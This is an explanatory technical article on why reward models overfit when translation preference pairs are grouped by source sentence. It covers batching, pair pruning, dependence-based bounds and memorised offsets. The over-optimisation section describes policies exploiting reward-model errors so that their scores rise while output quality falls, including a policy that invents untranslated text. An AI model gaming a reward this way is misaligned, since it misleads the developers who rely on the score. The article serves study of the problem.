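# Reward model overfitting when preference data is small and grouped by source sentence

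## Reward models and preference data that come in groups

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human judgements to give a text a single score, with higher scores for texts people find better. Developers build one when they can recognise good output but have no formula for it, as in machine translation. BLEU, a metric from 2002, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation, but Tan and Monz (2025) point out in *ReMedy* that metrics of this kind agree poorly with human judgement. Their system, also called ReMedy, is a reward model that scores a translation given its source sentence, with or without a reference.

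The simplest way to use such a score is best-of-n sampling, in which a translation system produces several candidates and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Developers can also use the score to train a text-generating model, called a policy. They use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy step by step so that its outputs score higher. The whole procedure, from collecting judgements to adjusting the policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

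*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2026), describes the usual way to build a reward model. The developer starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text and adds a small layer that turns the model's internal representation into one number, the score. The input contains both the source sentence and the response, so the score can depend on either of them or on how well they fit together.

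### From comparisons to a score

The reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same source sentence and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. The source sentence is an input with several candidate outputs, called responses, such as different English translations of a German sentence. In chat data, the user's prompt takes the place of the source sentence.

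In early experiments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when they had to give an absolute score. Comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores in tests on synthetic tasks. Translation ratings have the same weakness. Tan and Monz cite agreement between annotators of 0.2 to 0.45 on Kendall's tau, even for high-quality annotation. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation that would be 1 if two annotators put all the translations in the same order.

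A comparison yields only an order, while a reward model has to produce a number. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response over another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and the logistic function turns any difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives translation A a score of 1.2 and translation B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, e^(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/1.45, or about 0.69. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability because only the difference matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set it after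 training so that the human-written reference summaries in their data had an average score of zero.

The Bradley-Terry loss measures the model's error on a single pair. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator preferred A in the example, the loss is −ln(0.69), about 0.37. If the annotator preferred B, the loss is −ln(0.31), about 1.17. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs.

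The loss never quite reaches zero. A correctly ordered pair with a score difference of 3 still has a loss of about 0.05, and widening the difference to 6 lowers it to about 0.002. So even when the model orders every pair correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the scores further apart. Tan and Monz saw this with translations, where the scores kept growing until they added a penalty for any score above 3 or below −3. They attribute the problem partly to the similarity of the translations, since two translations of one sentence often differ only by an omission or a punctuation mark. This push towards certainty is risky when there are few pairs, because it applies equally to pairs where the annotator's choice was practically random.

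### Why the pairs come in groups

A preference label has a clear meaning only if both responses answer the same input. An annotator who prefers a translation of a weather report to a translation of a contract clause may be reacting to the weather report. Data collectors therefore obtain several responses to each source sentence and have annotators compare them. Comparing more responses per input also saves effort. Ziegler and colleagues showed their annotators four options at a time, which spreads the work of reading and understanding the input over more responses.

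The resulting data comes in source groups, each made up of all the responses and preference pairs that share one source sentence. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of responses, since k responses give k(k − 1)/2 pairs. For example, 4 responses give 6 pairs and 10 give 45.

Translation research routinely produces groups of this kind, because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has many systems translate the same test set every year. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) is a large re-annotation of WMT 2020 test sets in which each rater judged all ten translations of the documents they received, including human reference translations. The English–German part has 1,418 segments, each roughly a sentence. Ten translations of each would give up to 63,810 pairs, all drawn from the same 1,418 English segments. The raters gave ratings and error annotations, not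 preferences, but ratings are easy to convert into preference pairs. Tan and Monz take two translations of the same source and label the one with the higher human rating as preferred.

The groups have not shrunk since then. The human evaluation for WMT 2025 typically covered 18 systems per language pair, according to the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which gives 153 possible pairs of translations per segment. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) draws on the same format, with nine machine systems and one human reference, because it allows translations of the same source text to be compared.

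Comparisons of summaries and chat answers are grouped in the same way. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons between summaries of the same Reddit post, written by several models and by the post's own author. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human preferences, Lambert recounts that labellers ranked 4 to 9 answers to each prompt, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Large datasets can be grouped too. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) built a set of 300,000 comparisons from 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt. They used each sampled response in only one pair. This is impractical for most human data, where each response appears in several pairs.

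### The running example

A small translation project might have 200 German source sentences and 4 English translations of each, 800 translations in total. If annotators compare every translation with every other translation of the same sentence, they produce 6 preference pairs per sentence and 1,200 in all.

One of the sentences might be "Der Zug fällt heute aus", which tells passengers that a train will not run today. Its four translations are:

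- "The train is cancelled today."
- "The train has been cancelled for today."
- "The train is late today."
- "The train falls out today."

If the annotators prefer the translations in the order listed, the first wins all three of its comparisons and the last loses all three. The six pairs contain only four distinct English texts and one German text.

A dataset of 1,200 comparisons is small by the standards of the field. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 for summarisation and 5,000 to teach a model a style of writing, where another 15,000 made little difference. The data that Stiennon and colleagues released contain 64,832 comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models of many sizes and found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, none achieved a loss much better than chance. Going over the same data four times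 did not help, but four times as much new data helped a good deal. Their threshold comes from one set-up, with GPT-3-era models and a broad range of instructions, so it may not hold for translation in 2026. Researchers have also worked with less data. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) fits Bradley-Terry reward estimators for translation in a study of 800 translations. Still, with only 1,200 comparisons, a reward model has little to learn from beyond the particular sentences in its training data.

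### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Developers split their data into three parts to check whether a model has learned anything that applies to new data. They use the training data to adjust the model's weights and the validation data to choose settings, such as when to stop training. They use the test data only at the end, for a final estimate of performance.

Overfitting is a gap between a model's performance on its training data and its performance on data it has not seen. For reward models, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the response the annotator preferred gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. A model that ordered 98% of its training pairs correctly but only 65% of unseen pairs would have overfitted badly. A near-perfect training score is suspicious because people often disagree about which response is better. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues,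 the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so a model that reproduces almost every label has fitted many choices that a second careful reader would not have made. Reward models overfit so quickly that the most common practice, according to Lambert, is to go through the training data only once. Ziegler and colleagues also did this, citing their small amount of human data.

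Reward over-optimisation is a different failure, and it needs a policy. It occurs when a policy, in the course of raising its score, exploits the errors of a fixed reward model. Gao and colleagues measured it by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels and then optimised against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores went on rising. For best-of-n sampling the gold score followed the curve

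R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from their starting point, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and any optimisation past that point makes the outputs worse.

Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation by how the measurement fails. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. Under over-optimisation, the score improves on new outputs too, but it no longer tracks what people wanted. A developer can therefore detect overfitting from held-out pairs before any policy exists, but can detect over-optimisation only when someone judges the policy's outputs independently of the reward model.

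High accuracy does not protect a reward model against over-optimisation. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for subtitle translation on pairs of translations, one from GPT-4o and one from a weaker model. It reached 99.5% accuracy, which they attribute to the uniformity of the data. When they optimised a policy against it, the reward rose steadily, but the policy's translations were worse than those of a model trained directly on the stronger translations. The policy had begun translating text that was not in the source. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's output drifting away from the kind the reward model was trained on.

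The two failures are still connected, because an overfitted reward model has more errors to exploit. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out data withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of the mix of model size and data size behind that loss. The amount of data also limits how hard a developer can optimise. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the best attainable improvement grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. The fuller version of their bound replaces M with pM, where p is a stylised measure of how useful comparisons for one prompt are for another. They treat p as a side issue, but it is the main uncertainty for a developer with 200 sentences.

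When preference data are grouped by source sentence, "unseen" can mean that the comparison is new to the model or that the source sentence is new too, and held-out data test whether the model generalizes to new sentences only in the second case. Stiennon and colleagues set aside about 5% of their Reddit posts for validation, while Gao and colleagues describe their reserve as 10% of the comparisons. Suppose the translation project, whose 1,200 pairs come from about 200 sentences, sets aside 120 pairs at random. Those pairs are new to the model, but nearly all of their source sentences also appear in the training data. High accuracy on the 120 pairs could mean that the model has learned what makes an English rendering of a German sentence good, but it could equally mean that the model has learned that versions with "cancelled" win for the sentence about the train. A grouped split, which holds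 out all the pairs from some of the source sentences, ensures that the test sentences are new as well.

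## Why many pairs from one sentence teach less than their number suggests

The translation project's 1,200 preference pairs contain only 800 distinct translations. A reward model gives each translation one score, so its predictions for all six pairs about the cancelled train depend on four scores. Only the differences between scores matter, and only three of the six differences are independent. In general, K responses give K(K − 1)/2 pairs but only K − 1 independent differences.

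### How much information a ranking holds

The labels overlap in the same way. In the train example, the labels that put first over second, second over third and third over fourth determine the whole ranking. If the annotators are consistent, the other three labels follow from these.

Information theory puts a number on the overlap. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. There are 24 ways to rank four translations, so a ranking holds at most log2(24), or about 4.6 bits, while six unrelated labels could hold 6. The discrepancy grows with the size of the group:

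| Responses per sentence | Preference pairs | Free score differences | Most a ranking can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 4.6 bits |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 18.5 bits |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 21.8 bits |
| 18 | 153 | 17 | 52.5 bits |

Each label carries at most 0.76 bits when a sentence has four responses, and at most 0.34 when it has 18, the typical number of systems in the WMT 2025 evaluation. By this measure, the translation project's 1,200 labels hold up to 917 bits, only about a quarter less than their number suggests, but all of those bits concern the same 200 German sentences.

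Some reward models use a loss that counts each ranking only once. Lambert describes one such loss, which was used to develop the early chat models Starling 7B and 34B. It is based on the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings. Plackett-Luce treats a ranking of four responses as three choices: the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. A reward model that gives all four responses the same score assigns any ranking a probability of 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24, so its loss is 4.6 bits, the most information a ranking of four responses can hold. The Bradley-Terry loss for the same reward model, summed over the six pairs, is 6 bits.

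Real labels are noisy, so the value of the extra pairs depends on how the annotators produced them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, that their labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. If each labeller independently matches some true order with the same probability, that probability is about 84%, and one label carries at most 0.36 bits about the true order. Six separate judgements then carry at most a little over 2 bits, well short of 4.6. All six are useful, because each helps average out the errors in the others.

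Annotator errors don't average out across pairs derived from a single ranking. If an annotator misreads "The train has been cancelled for today" and ranks it last, that one mistake makes two of the six labels wrong. The six labels are still consistent with each other, so the error can't be detected from them. InstructGPT's pairs came from rankings, and Tan and Monz derive theirs from ratings, so both datasets have this weakness.

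Separate judgements can also contradict each other. Four responses form six pairs, and 40 of the 64 ways to label those pairs contain a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, so a reward model must get at least one of its labels wrong. *Cheems* (2025) describes this problem in a Chinese preference dataset for which GPT-4o compared every pair of responses to each prompt. *Cheems* filtered the labels with a reward model trained on human judgements, keeping only those that formed a consistent partial order. A reward model trained on the filtered labels reached 82.1% accuracy on instructions from real users, compared with 74.3% for the unfiltered labels. The filter also brought human judgement into the data, so removing the cycles may account for only part of the gain.

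*SemOPT* (2026) takes a more favourable view of derived pairs. It trains a reward model to judge whether a program correctly represents a written optimisation problem, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect program. It argues that pairing each correct program with several incorrect ones expands the effective training set and makes the model less prone to fit surface patterns than labelling each program separately. Three correct and five incorrect programs make 15 pairs, but these contain no more information than the original eight labels, so any benefit must come from comparing programs within one problem.

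### Repeated exposure within one pass

Overlapping labels also affect training. In the simplest set-up, a program shuffles all the preference pairs and updates the model's weights after each small batch. The six pairs about the train usually end up in different batches, so each translation contributes to three separate updates and the German sentence to six.

Four translations form six pairs, and each translation appears in three of them, so one pass over the pairs is three passes over the translations. For K responses it is K − 1 passes, or eight for a group of nine and 17 for a group of 18. A developer who trains for a single epoch (one pass over the data) to avoid overfitting may therefore be training for many epochs without noticing.

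Suppose the model first trains on the pair in which "cancelled today" beats "late today". It can lower its loss by learning that a wrong meaning is worse than a stiff phrase, which would help with other sentences. It can also simply raise its score for the exact English sentence "The train is cancelled today". That translation wins two more comparisons later in the pass, so the higher score lowers the loss on those too. Some later labels also follow logically from earlier ones. If the six pairs come in random order, the previous pairs already imply the label for a little over one of them on average.

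Training on many pairs from one sentence is only roughly like training for several epochs, because each translation is compared with a different one each time. "The train is late today" wins one comparison and loses two, so its updates partly cancel out. In contrast, all three updates for the best translation raise its score, and all three for the worst lower it.

Repetition also makes training loss a less reliable measure of performance on unseen data. In a single pass over independent examples, the loss on each new batch is a fair estimate of that performance because the model has not yet trained on the batch. When the pairs are shuffled, most batches contain translations the model has already trained on, so a falling training loss can partly reflect memorization.

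### How InstructGPT's developers grouped the pairs

Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model of 6 billion parameters on rankings of 4 to 9 responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. When they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the model overfitted within a single pass, which they attributed to the strong correlation between comparisons from the same labelling task. The model also overfitted quickly when they trained it for several epochs, and they reasoned that repeating responses within an epoch had the same effect.

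Their solution was to treat all the comparisons for a prompt as one batch element. The program scores each response once, calculates the loss for every pair from those scores and averages the results. For one prompt x, the loss is

L = −(1 / (K choose 2)) · Σ ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where the sum runs over all pairs, y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other, σ is the logistic function, and (K choose 2) is the number of pairs. Each batch held 64 prompts, and so up to 2,304 comparisons. The weights changed only after the whole batch, so the model could not use what it had learned from one comparison to predict another for the same prompt.

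One effect of this change is that each response contributes to one update instead of K − 1. Ouyang and colleagues credit this reduction with stopping the overfitting.

The factor in front of the sum also gives every prompt equal weight. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count more than a prompt with four, because it contributes 36 terms instead of 6. Lambert gives this as a reason for the factor, while Ouyang and colleagues stress overfitting and the amount of computation. In the translation project, every sentence has four translations, so the factor is the same for every group and only rescales the loss.

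Grouping the pairs saves computation. A program that handles each pair separately has to score both translations in every pair, which comes to 2,400 translations in one pass over the project's data. With grouping, it has to score only 800.

Ouyang and colleagues report "much improved validation accuracy and log loss" after the change, but give no figures. Their validation prompts came from users who were absent from the training data, so the improvement was not just better recall of training prompts. They did not isolate any of the three effects. Grouping can also reduce the number of weight updates. With 64 prompts per batch, 33,000 prompts require about 516 updates, while batches of 64 shuffled pairs would require between 3,100 and 18,600, depending on group size. Some of the improvement could come from making fewer updates, each using more pairs. A run with shuffled pairs in much larger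 batches would test this, and a run with shuffled pairs weighted by 1/(K choose 2) would show how much the equal weighting matters.

*Cheems* uses a similar method. It puts all the responses to a prompt in one batch if they fit and moves any excess to later batches, so that no response appears in two batches, even if some comparisons are lost. It cites the InstructGPT paper on overfitting but presents the saving in computation as more important. Its ablation study tests how the dataset was built but not the batching.

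### Leaving out pairs that follow from others

Developers can also reduce repetition by discarding pairs. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each scientist five AI-generated hypotheses based on that scientist's recent papers. The scientists rated the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and the researchers converted the ratings into preference pairs to train a reward model.

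Five hypotheses give ten possible pairs, but Bao and colleagues kept only the four between neighbours in the ranking. The other six follow by transitivity. The paper's loss function also uses the size of the rating gap, but these gaps add up along the ranking, so the discarded pairs add no information about strength of preference either. Each hypothesis appears in 1.6 pairs on average, compared with four when all ten pairs are used.

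When the training data included the inferable pairs, the model reached about 90% accuracy in training but less than 60% on test pairs. With only neighbouring pairs, its training and test accuracy stayed close. This is the clearest published sign that inferable pairs encourage memorisation, but the paper reports the comparison in one sentence and gives no settings for the run with all the pairs.

Using only neighbouring pairs may improve accuracy on new data only slightly. In the experiments that Bao and colleagues used to choose a base model, the same network peaked at about 61.5% test accuracy with neighbouring pairs, compared with the "less than 60%" they report for the full set. Their tuned models for particular fields later reached 62% to 69% in biology and social science. Most of the visible change is in training accuracy, and some of that drop would probably occur even if the model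 memorised just as much, because neighbouring hypotheses have the closest ratings and are therefore the hardest to order.

Ties also complicate the rule. Bao and colleagues excluded tied pairs from training because this improved accuracy. If the second and third hypotheses tie and that pair is dropped, the remaining pairs no longer imply that the first hypothesis beats the third. A more careful rule would keep one comparison that spans the tie, such as the first hypothesis against the third.

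In the translation project, the rule would keep three of the six pairs for each sentence, or 600 in all. If the pairs came from ratings, as they do in Tan and Monz's method, the discarded half would only repeat information in the pairs that were kept. If annotators judged all six pairs separately, the discarded half would contain independent evidence, and grouping the pairs in one batch would be better because it keeps every judgement.

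### Counting independent examples

Learning theory can be used to estimate how many independent examples a set of overlapping pairs is worth. It uses a dependency graph, in which each preference pair is a point and a line joins any two points that might depend on each other. The graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed so that no two joined points share a colour. Points of the same colour are independent, so a low chromatic number means little dependence. *Graph-based Generalization Bounds for Learning Binary Relations* (2013) describes the chromatic number as roughly the "amount of dependence" in the data.

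A survey by Zhang and Amini (2022), *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, shows how this number enters a guarantee about new data. If errors are measured from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model in a given class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + 2C + √(χ ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of training pairs, χ is the chromatic number (strictly, a fractional version of it), and C measures how flexible the class of models is. The last term accounts for the chance that the training data are unrepresentative. It depends on n/χ, which acts as the number of independent examples.

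In the translation project, all six pairs for a sentence depend on that sentence, so they need six different colours. Pairs from other sentences can reuse the same six. The chromatic number is therefore 6, and n/χ is 1,200/6 = 200, the number of source sentences. For a 95% guarantee, the last term is 8.7 percentage points. Treating the 1,200 pairs as independent would understate it as 3.5 points.

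If pairs instead depend on each other only when they share a translation, three colours are enough, one for each of the three rounds described earlier, and the project has 400 independent examples. The choice of assumption matters far more for the dataset of Aouad and colleagues, in which no response appears twice. That dataset counts as 300,000 independent examples if only shared responses make pairs dependent, but as 1,000 if shared prompts do. Translations of the same sentence share its difficulties and often its annotator, so the lower count is safer. It is also a worst case, because the graph records whether two pairs could be dependent but not how strongly. The design effect, a correction from survey statistics, accounts for the strength of the correlation.

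Other kinds of guarantee use the same graph. *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) applies it to ranking problems, where the chromatic number is easy to calculate, though it is very hard to calculate for graphs in general. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) notes that its bounds become trivial when the chromatic number is n/2. This would happen with a preference dataset if half its pairs came from one source sentence and half from another.

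For large networks, the main weakness of these bounds is the flexibility term. Zhang and Amini show that for a linear model with limited weights, C shrinks in proportion to √(χ/n), so it too depends on the number of sentences. A large network may be able to fit any labels on one pair per sentence. C is then 1/2 and 2C is 1, so the bound on the error rate exceeds 100% and gives no information about accuracy. A reward model built from a language model with billions of weights can almost certainly do this with 200 sentences.

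Zhang and Amini also cover bounds that replace C with a measure of stability, meaning how much a model's loss can change when one example is removed from its training data. With equal source groups, these bounds also depend on the number of sentences. But they are useful only if the effect of a single example shrinks as the dataset grows, and a model that memorises labels does not meet this condition. Neither approach can predict how accurate a large reward model will be. Both show that, in the worst case, adding a fifth translation of each of the project's 200 sentences would raise the number of pairs from 1,200 to 2,000 but leave the number of independent examples at 200.

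## What a reward model can memorise about a sentence

A reward model has memorised a preference pair if it orders the pair correctly only because that pair, or another from the same source group, was in its training data. Memorising can mean storing any of four things, each with a different effect on how the model handles new data. The sentence about the cancelled train, "Der Zug fällt heute aus", illustrates all four.

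A *sentence offset* is an amount that the reward model adds to the score of every response to one source sentence. The German verb "ausfallen" can split, with "aus" moving to the end of the sentence, so a system that overlooks "aus" will mistranslate "fällt" as "falls". If the reward model learned that a source sentence with this verb tends to get bad translations, it might subtract one point from the scores of all four translations.

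*Response recall* is a score that the model attaches to one particular response. The model scores "The train is cancelled today" highly because that exact text won its comparisons in training. It can do this without having learned any German or what made the text win.

A *sentence-specific cue* is a feature of the response that the model relies on for only one source sentence. For the sentence about the train, the model can learn to prefer translations that contain "cancelled". This rule decides four of the six pairs, since two of the four translations contain the word. If the project had collected only one right and one wrong translation of each sentence, one word per sentence could decide every comparison.

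A *general shortcut* is a feature that predicts the labels across the whole dataset but doesn't itself make a translation good. If the winning translations happen to be shorter, the model can favour short translations everywhere. If one translation system wins most of the time, the model can learn to recognise that system's style. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reports a similar effect in chat data, where reward models were sensitive to which of 21 chat models had written a response. This is memorisation in a slightly loose sense, because the model has stored a fact about the dataset rather than about any one sentence.

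### Why the offset cancels in a comparison

Any reward model's score for a response y to a source sentence x splits into two parts:

r(x, y) = b(x) + s(x, y)

Here b(x) is the model's average score for the responses to x, and s(x, y) is the amount by which one response lies above or below that average. The sentence offset is b(x). For two translations A and B of the same sentence,

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = [b(x) + s(x, A)] − [b(x) + s(x, B)] = s(x, A) − s(x, B)

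The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on this difference. The offset therefore has no effect on the probability, the loss or the accuracy.

The offset b(x) also has no effect on the training updates. In the earlier example, translations with scores of 1.2 and 0.4 gave a probability of 0.69 that the annotator would choose A. If the annotator does choose A, a small increase in r(A) lowers the loss at a rate of 0.31, and a small increase in r(B) raises it at the same rate. Changing b(x) moves both scores by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. This holds for every pair and either label, so the model cannot learn an offset, or correct a wrong one, from any number of comparisons within sentences.

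*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) states the same result in terms of equivalent models, since adding any constant that depends only on the prompt to a model's rewards leaves the training objective unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy directly on preference pairs, extends the result to Plackett-Luce rankings. It also shows that equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policy when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, because a policy chooses only the response, not the prompt.

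The offset can still be nonzero. All the scores share the same weights, so updates that change s(x, y) can also shift b(x), and two reward models may end up with very different offsets. Eisenstein and colleagues ran into this problem when combining several reward models. Suppose one model scores two translations 1 and 0, while another, with a much higher offset, scores them 10 and 11. The models rank the translations in opposite orders, but taking the lower score for each translation gives 1 and 0, so the second model has no influence. To address this, they added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. When the data contain every pair for a sentence, this penalty is smallest at b(x) = 0. Tan and Monz's limit on scores beyond 3 and −3 also restrains the offset, although they introduced it for a different reason.

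Developers should therefore be careful about using raw scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect on later training, rather than treating its score as an absolute measure. For example, if a translation agency sent every translation scoring below zero to a human editor, it would be using a threshold that the preference comparisons did not determine.

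The proof covers only what the model adds equally to every response's score. A model that recognises difficult sentences might also prefer literal translations of them, which would change the order of the responses. That preference is part of s(x, y), so it counts as a cue or a shortcut. What a reward model memorises from comparisons within sentences can improve its accuracy only through response recall, sentence-specific cues or general shortcuts.

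### Ratings and comparisons between sentences

A model that predicts absolute ratings has to learn each sentence's offset, because a wrong offset makes every prediction for that sentence wrong. Suppose annotators give four translations of a legal clause ratings of 40, 35, 30 and 25, and four translations of a greeting ratings of 95, 90, 90 and 85. A model that predicts only the average for each sentence, 32.5 and 90, accounts for 97% of the variance in the eight ratings. But it can't rank any two translations of the same sentence, because it gives them the same score.

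COMET, a widely used translation metric trained on human ratings, shows signs of having learned to score some source sentences higher than others regardless of the translation. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave it empty translations, which should all receive the same score, but the scores varied with the source sentence. They attribute this to a learned bias based on the difficulty of the source, citing earlier models whose predictions from the source alone correlated somewhat with human ratings. COMET's training data probably contained no empty translations, so the test doesn't show how large the bias is for ordinary translations.

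They also removed the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German training data, which raised its average rating. The average score for an unchanged set of test translations then rose from 0.770 to 0.790. In another experiment, they trained a version in which each translation began with the year of its data. The same test translations scored 0.737 on average with the tag "2019" and 0.749 with the tag "2021", while the average training ratings for those years were 0.721 and 0.749. A model can learn an offset for a single sentence in the same way as it learns one for a language pair or a year.

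A feature acts as a shortcut if it varies between responses to the same sentence, and as an offset if it does not. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested both cases with MetricX-24 QE, a learned metric that scores translations without a reference. They first joined error-free segments into longer passages. Going from one segment to five lowered the score by 4 to 8 points out of 100, depending on the language. Because the source and the translation grew together, this penalty would largely cancel between two translations of the same passage.

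Zhang and colleagues then compared shorter and longer translations of the same source, using 1,759 pairs that two professional annotators had judged equal in quality. MetricX-24 QE favoured the shorter translation in 56.4% of pairs when translating from English and 51.9% when translating into English. The two translations in a pair differ in length, so this bias doesn't cancel when their scores are compared. Larger versions were no less biased, which suggests that the problem lies in the training data.

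A reward model can also learn an offset from pairwise data if the two responses in a pair come from different source sentences. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for comparing responses to different prompts. They show that, under fairly general assumptions, such responses differ more in quality on average, so annotators should make fewer mistakes. But the score difference then includes b(x₁) − b(x₂), which does not cancel.

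Their example assumes that response quality is normally distributed for each prompt. For one combination of annotator skill and spread in quality, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality is also normally distributed across prompts, with the same spread, comparing responses to different prompts raises the share of correct labels to 72.5%. But a model that used only each prompt's average quality, and no information about the responses, would order 75% of these cross-prompt pairs correctly, while doing no better than chance on same-prompt pairs. Much of what a model learns from the more accurate labels is therefore the offset.

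### What helps on new data

The table shows whether each kind of memorisation helps with comparisons the model has not trained on, assuming both responses translate the same sentence.

| What the model has stored | New pair of old responses | New response to an old sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence offset | No | No | No |
| Response recall | Yes | Partly | No, unless the same text recurs |
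| Sentence-specific cue | Yes | Yes, if the responses differ on the cue | No, unless the cue is a true rule |
| General shortcut | Yes | Yes, if the pattern still holds | Yes, if the pattern still holds |

Response recall helps with new pairs of old responses because the remembered scores already put them in order.

Memorised scores also help when a new translation is compared with an old one. Suppose annotators add a fifth translation of the train sentence, and it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The old best and second-best translations beat it with probabilities of 4/5 and 3/5, and it beats the old third and worst with probabilities of 3/5 and 4/5. A model that has memorised the four old scores, and scores every new translation between the old second and third, would therefore get 70% of these comparisons right on average without using the new translation's text.

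Memorised scores help a reward model compare two new translations only if those translations resemble ones in its training data. How far a memorised score carries over to paraphrases depends on how the model computes scores. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the usual reward model, which has an added scoring layer, with an implicit reward model, which scores a response by how much more probable it is under the trained language model than under the original one. According to their analysis, raising an implicit model's score for one response can leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it.

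A model with a scoring layer works from its internal representation of the text, where paraphrases are often close together. In experiments with six language models, Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind were more robust when the test responses were paraphrased or translated into another language. Such a model would probably transfer its score for "The train is cancelled today" to "Today's train is cancelled". It could do this without using the German source sentence, even though the result looks like an understanding of German.

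Only general shortcuts routinely carry over to new sentences. Holding out whole source sentences therefore does not reveal them if the same translation systems and annotators produced the test data. These shortcuts fail when the pattern they rely on changes, for example when a new system's translations are good but long.

### Why a few sentences are easy to memorise

A large pretrained model has more than enough features to memorise every response in a small dataset. Suppose its internal representation of a text is 2,048 numbers, a plausible size for a small language model. The scoring layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The translation project has 200 sentences with three independent score differences each, or 600 in all. Each target difference gives one linear equation in the 2,048 weights. If the 600 equations are linearly independent, some set of weights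 satisfies them all, whatever the target differences are.

Even if the developer froze the rest of the model, the scoring layer could then reproduce any ranking of the translations for all 200 sentences, including rankings unrelated to quality. Giving near-identical translations different scores would require large weights, because their representations barely differ. Training the whole network reduces the need for large weights by changing the representations too.

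Training will not necessarily find such a solution, even though it exists. The outcome depends partly on how often the data contradict a cue. Suppose a verb occurs in one of every 1,000 sentences. If one of the project's 200 sentences contains it, there is an 82% chance that none of the other 199 does. In that case, a wrong cue for the verb never raises the training loss. With 20,000 sentences, about 20 would contain the verb, and a cue that worked for only one of them would soon raise the loss. Collecting more translations of the same sentence doesn't have this effect, because the additional pairs tend to confirm the cue.

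Coincidences add to the problem when there are few source sentences. Suppose 10,000 irrelevant features, such as particular words or punctuation marks, each differ within a single pair in each of five sentences. Each feature has a 1 in 16 chance of always being on the same side, either the winner's or the loser's, so about 625 would look like perfect predictors. With 50 sentences, the expected number would be practically zero.

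Pretraining can also make the right rule easy to learn, so a reward model trained on a small dataset will not necessarily memorise it. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model for an agent in a video game. When the reward model used representations from an agent already trained to imitate human players, it reached over 90% accuracy on held-out trajectories with only about 100 comparisons. It was less accurate with random features. The task was much easier than judging translations, though, because a computer program labelled the comparisons by a fixed rule, based mainly on whether the agent had reached the correct one of three launch pads.

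### Random labels

The standard demonstration that networks can memorise comes from image recognition. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained ordinary networks on 50,000 images with random labels. The networks learned the random labels perfectly but did no better than chance on test images. The same networks generalised well when the labels were real, so the capacity to memorise could not by itself explain when a network overfits.

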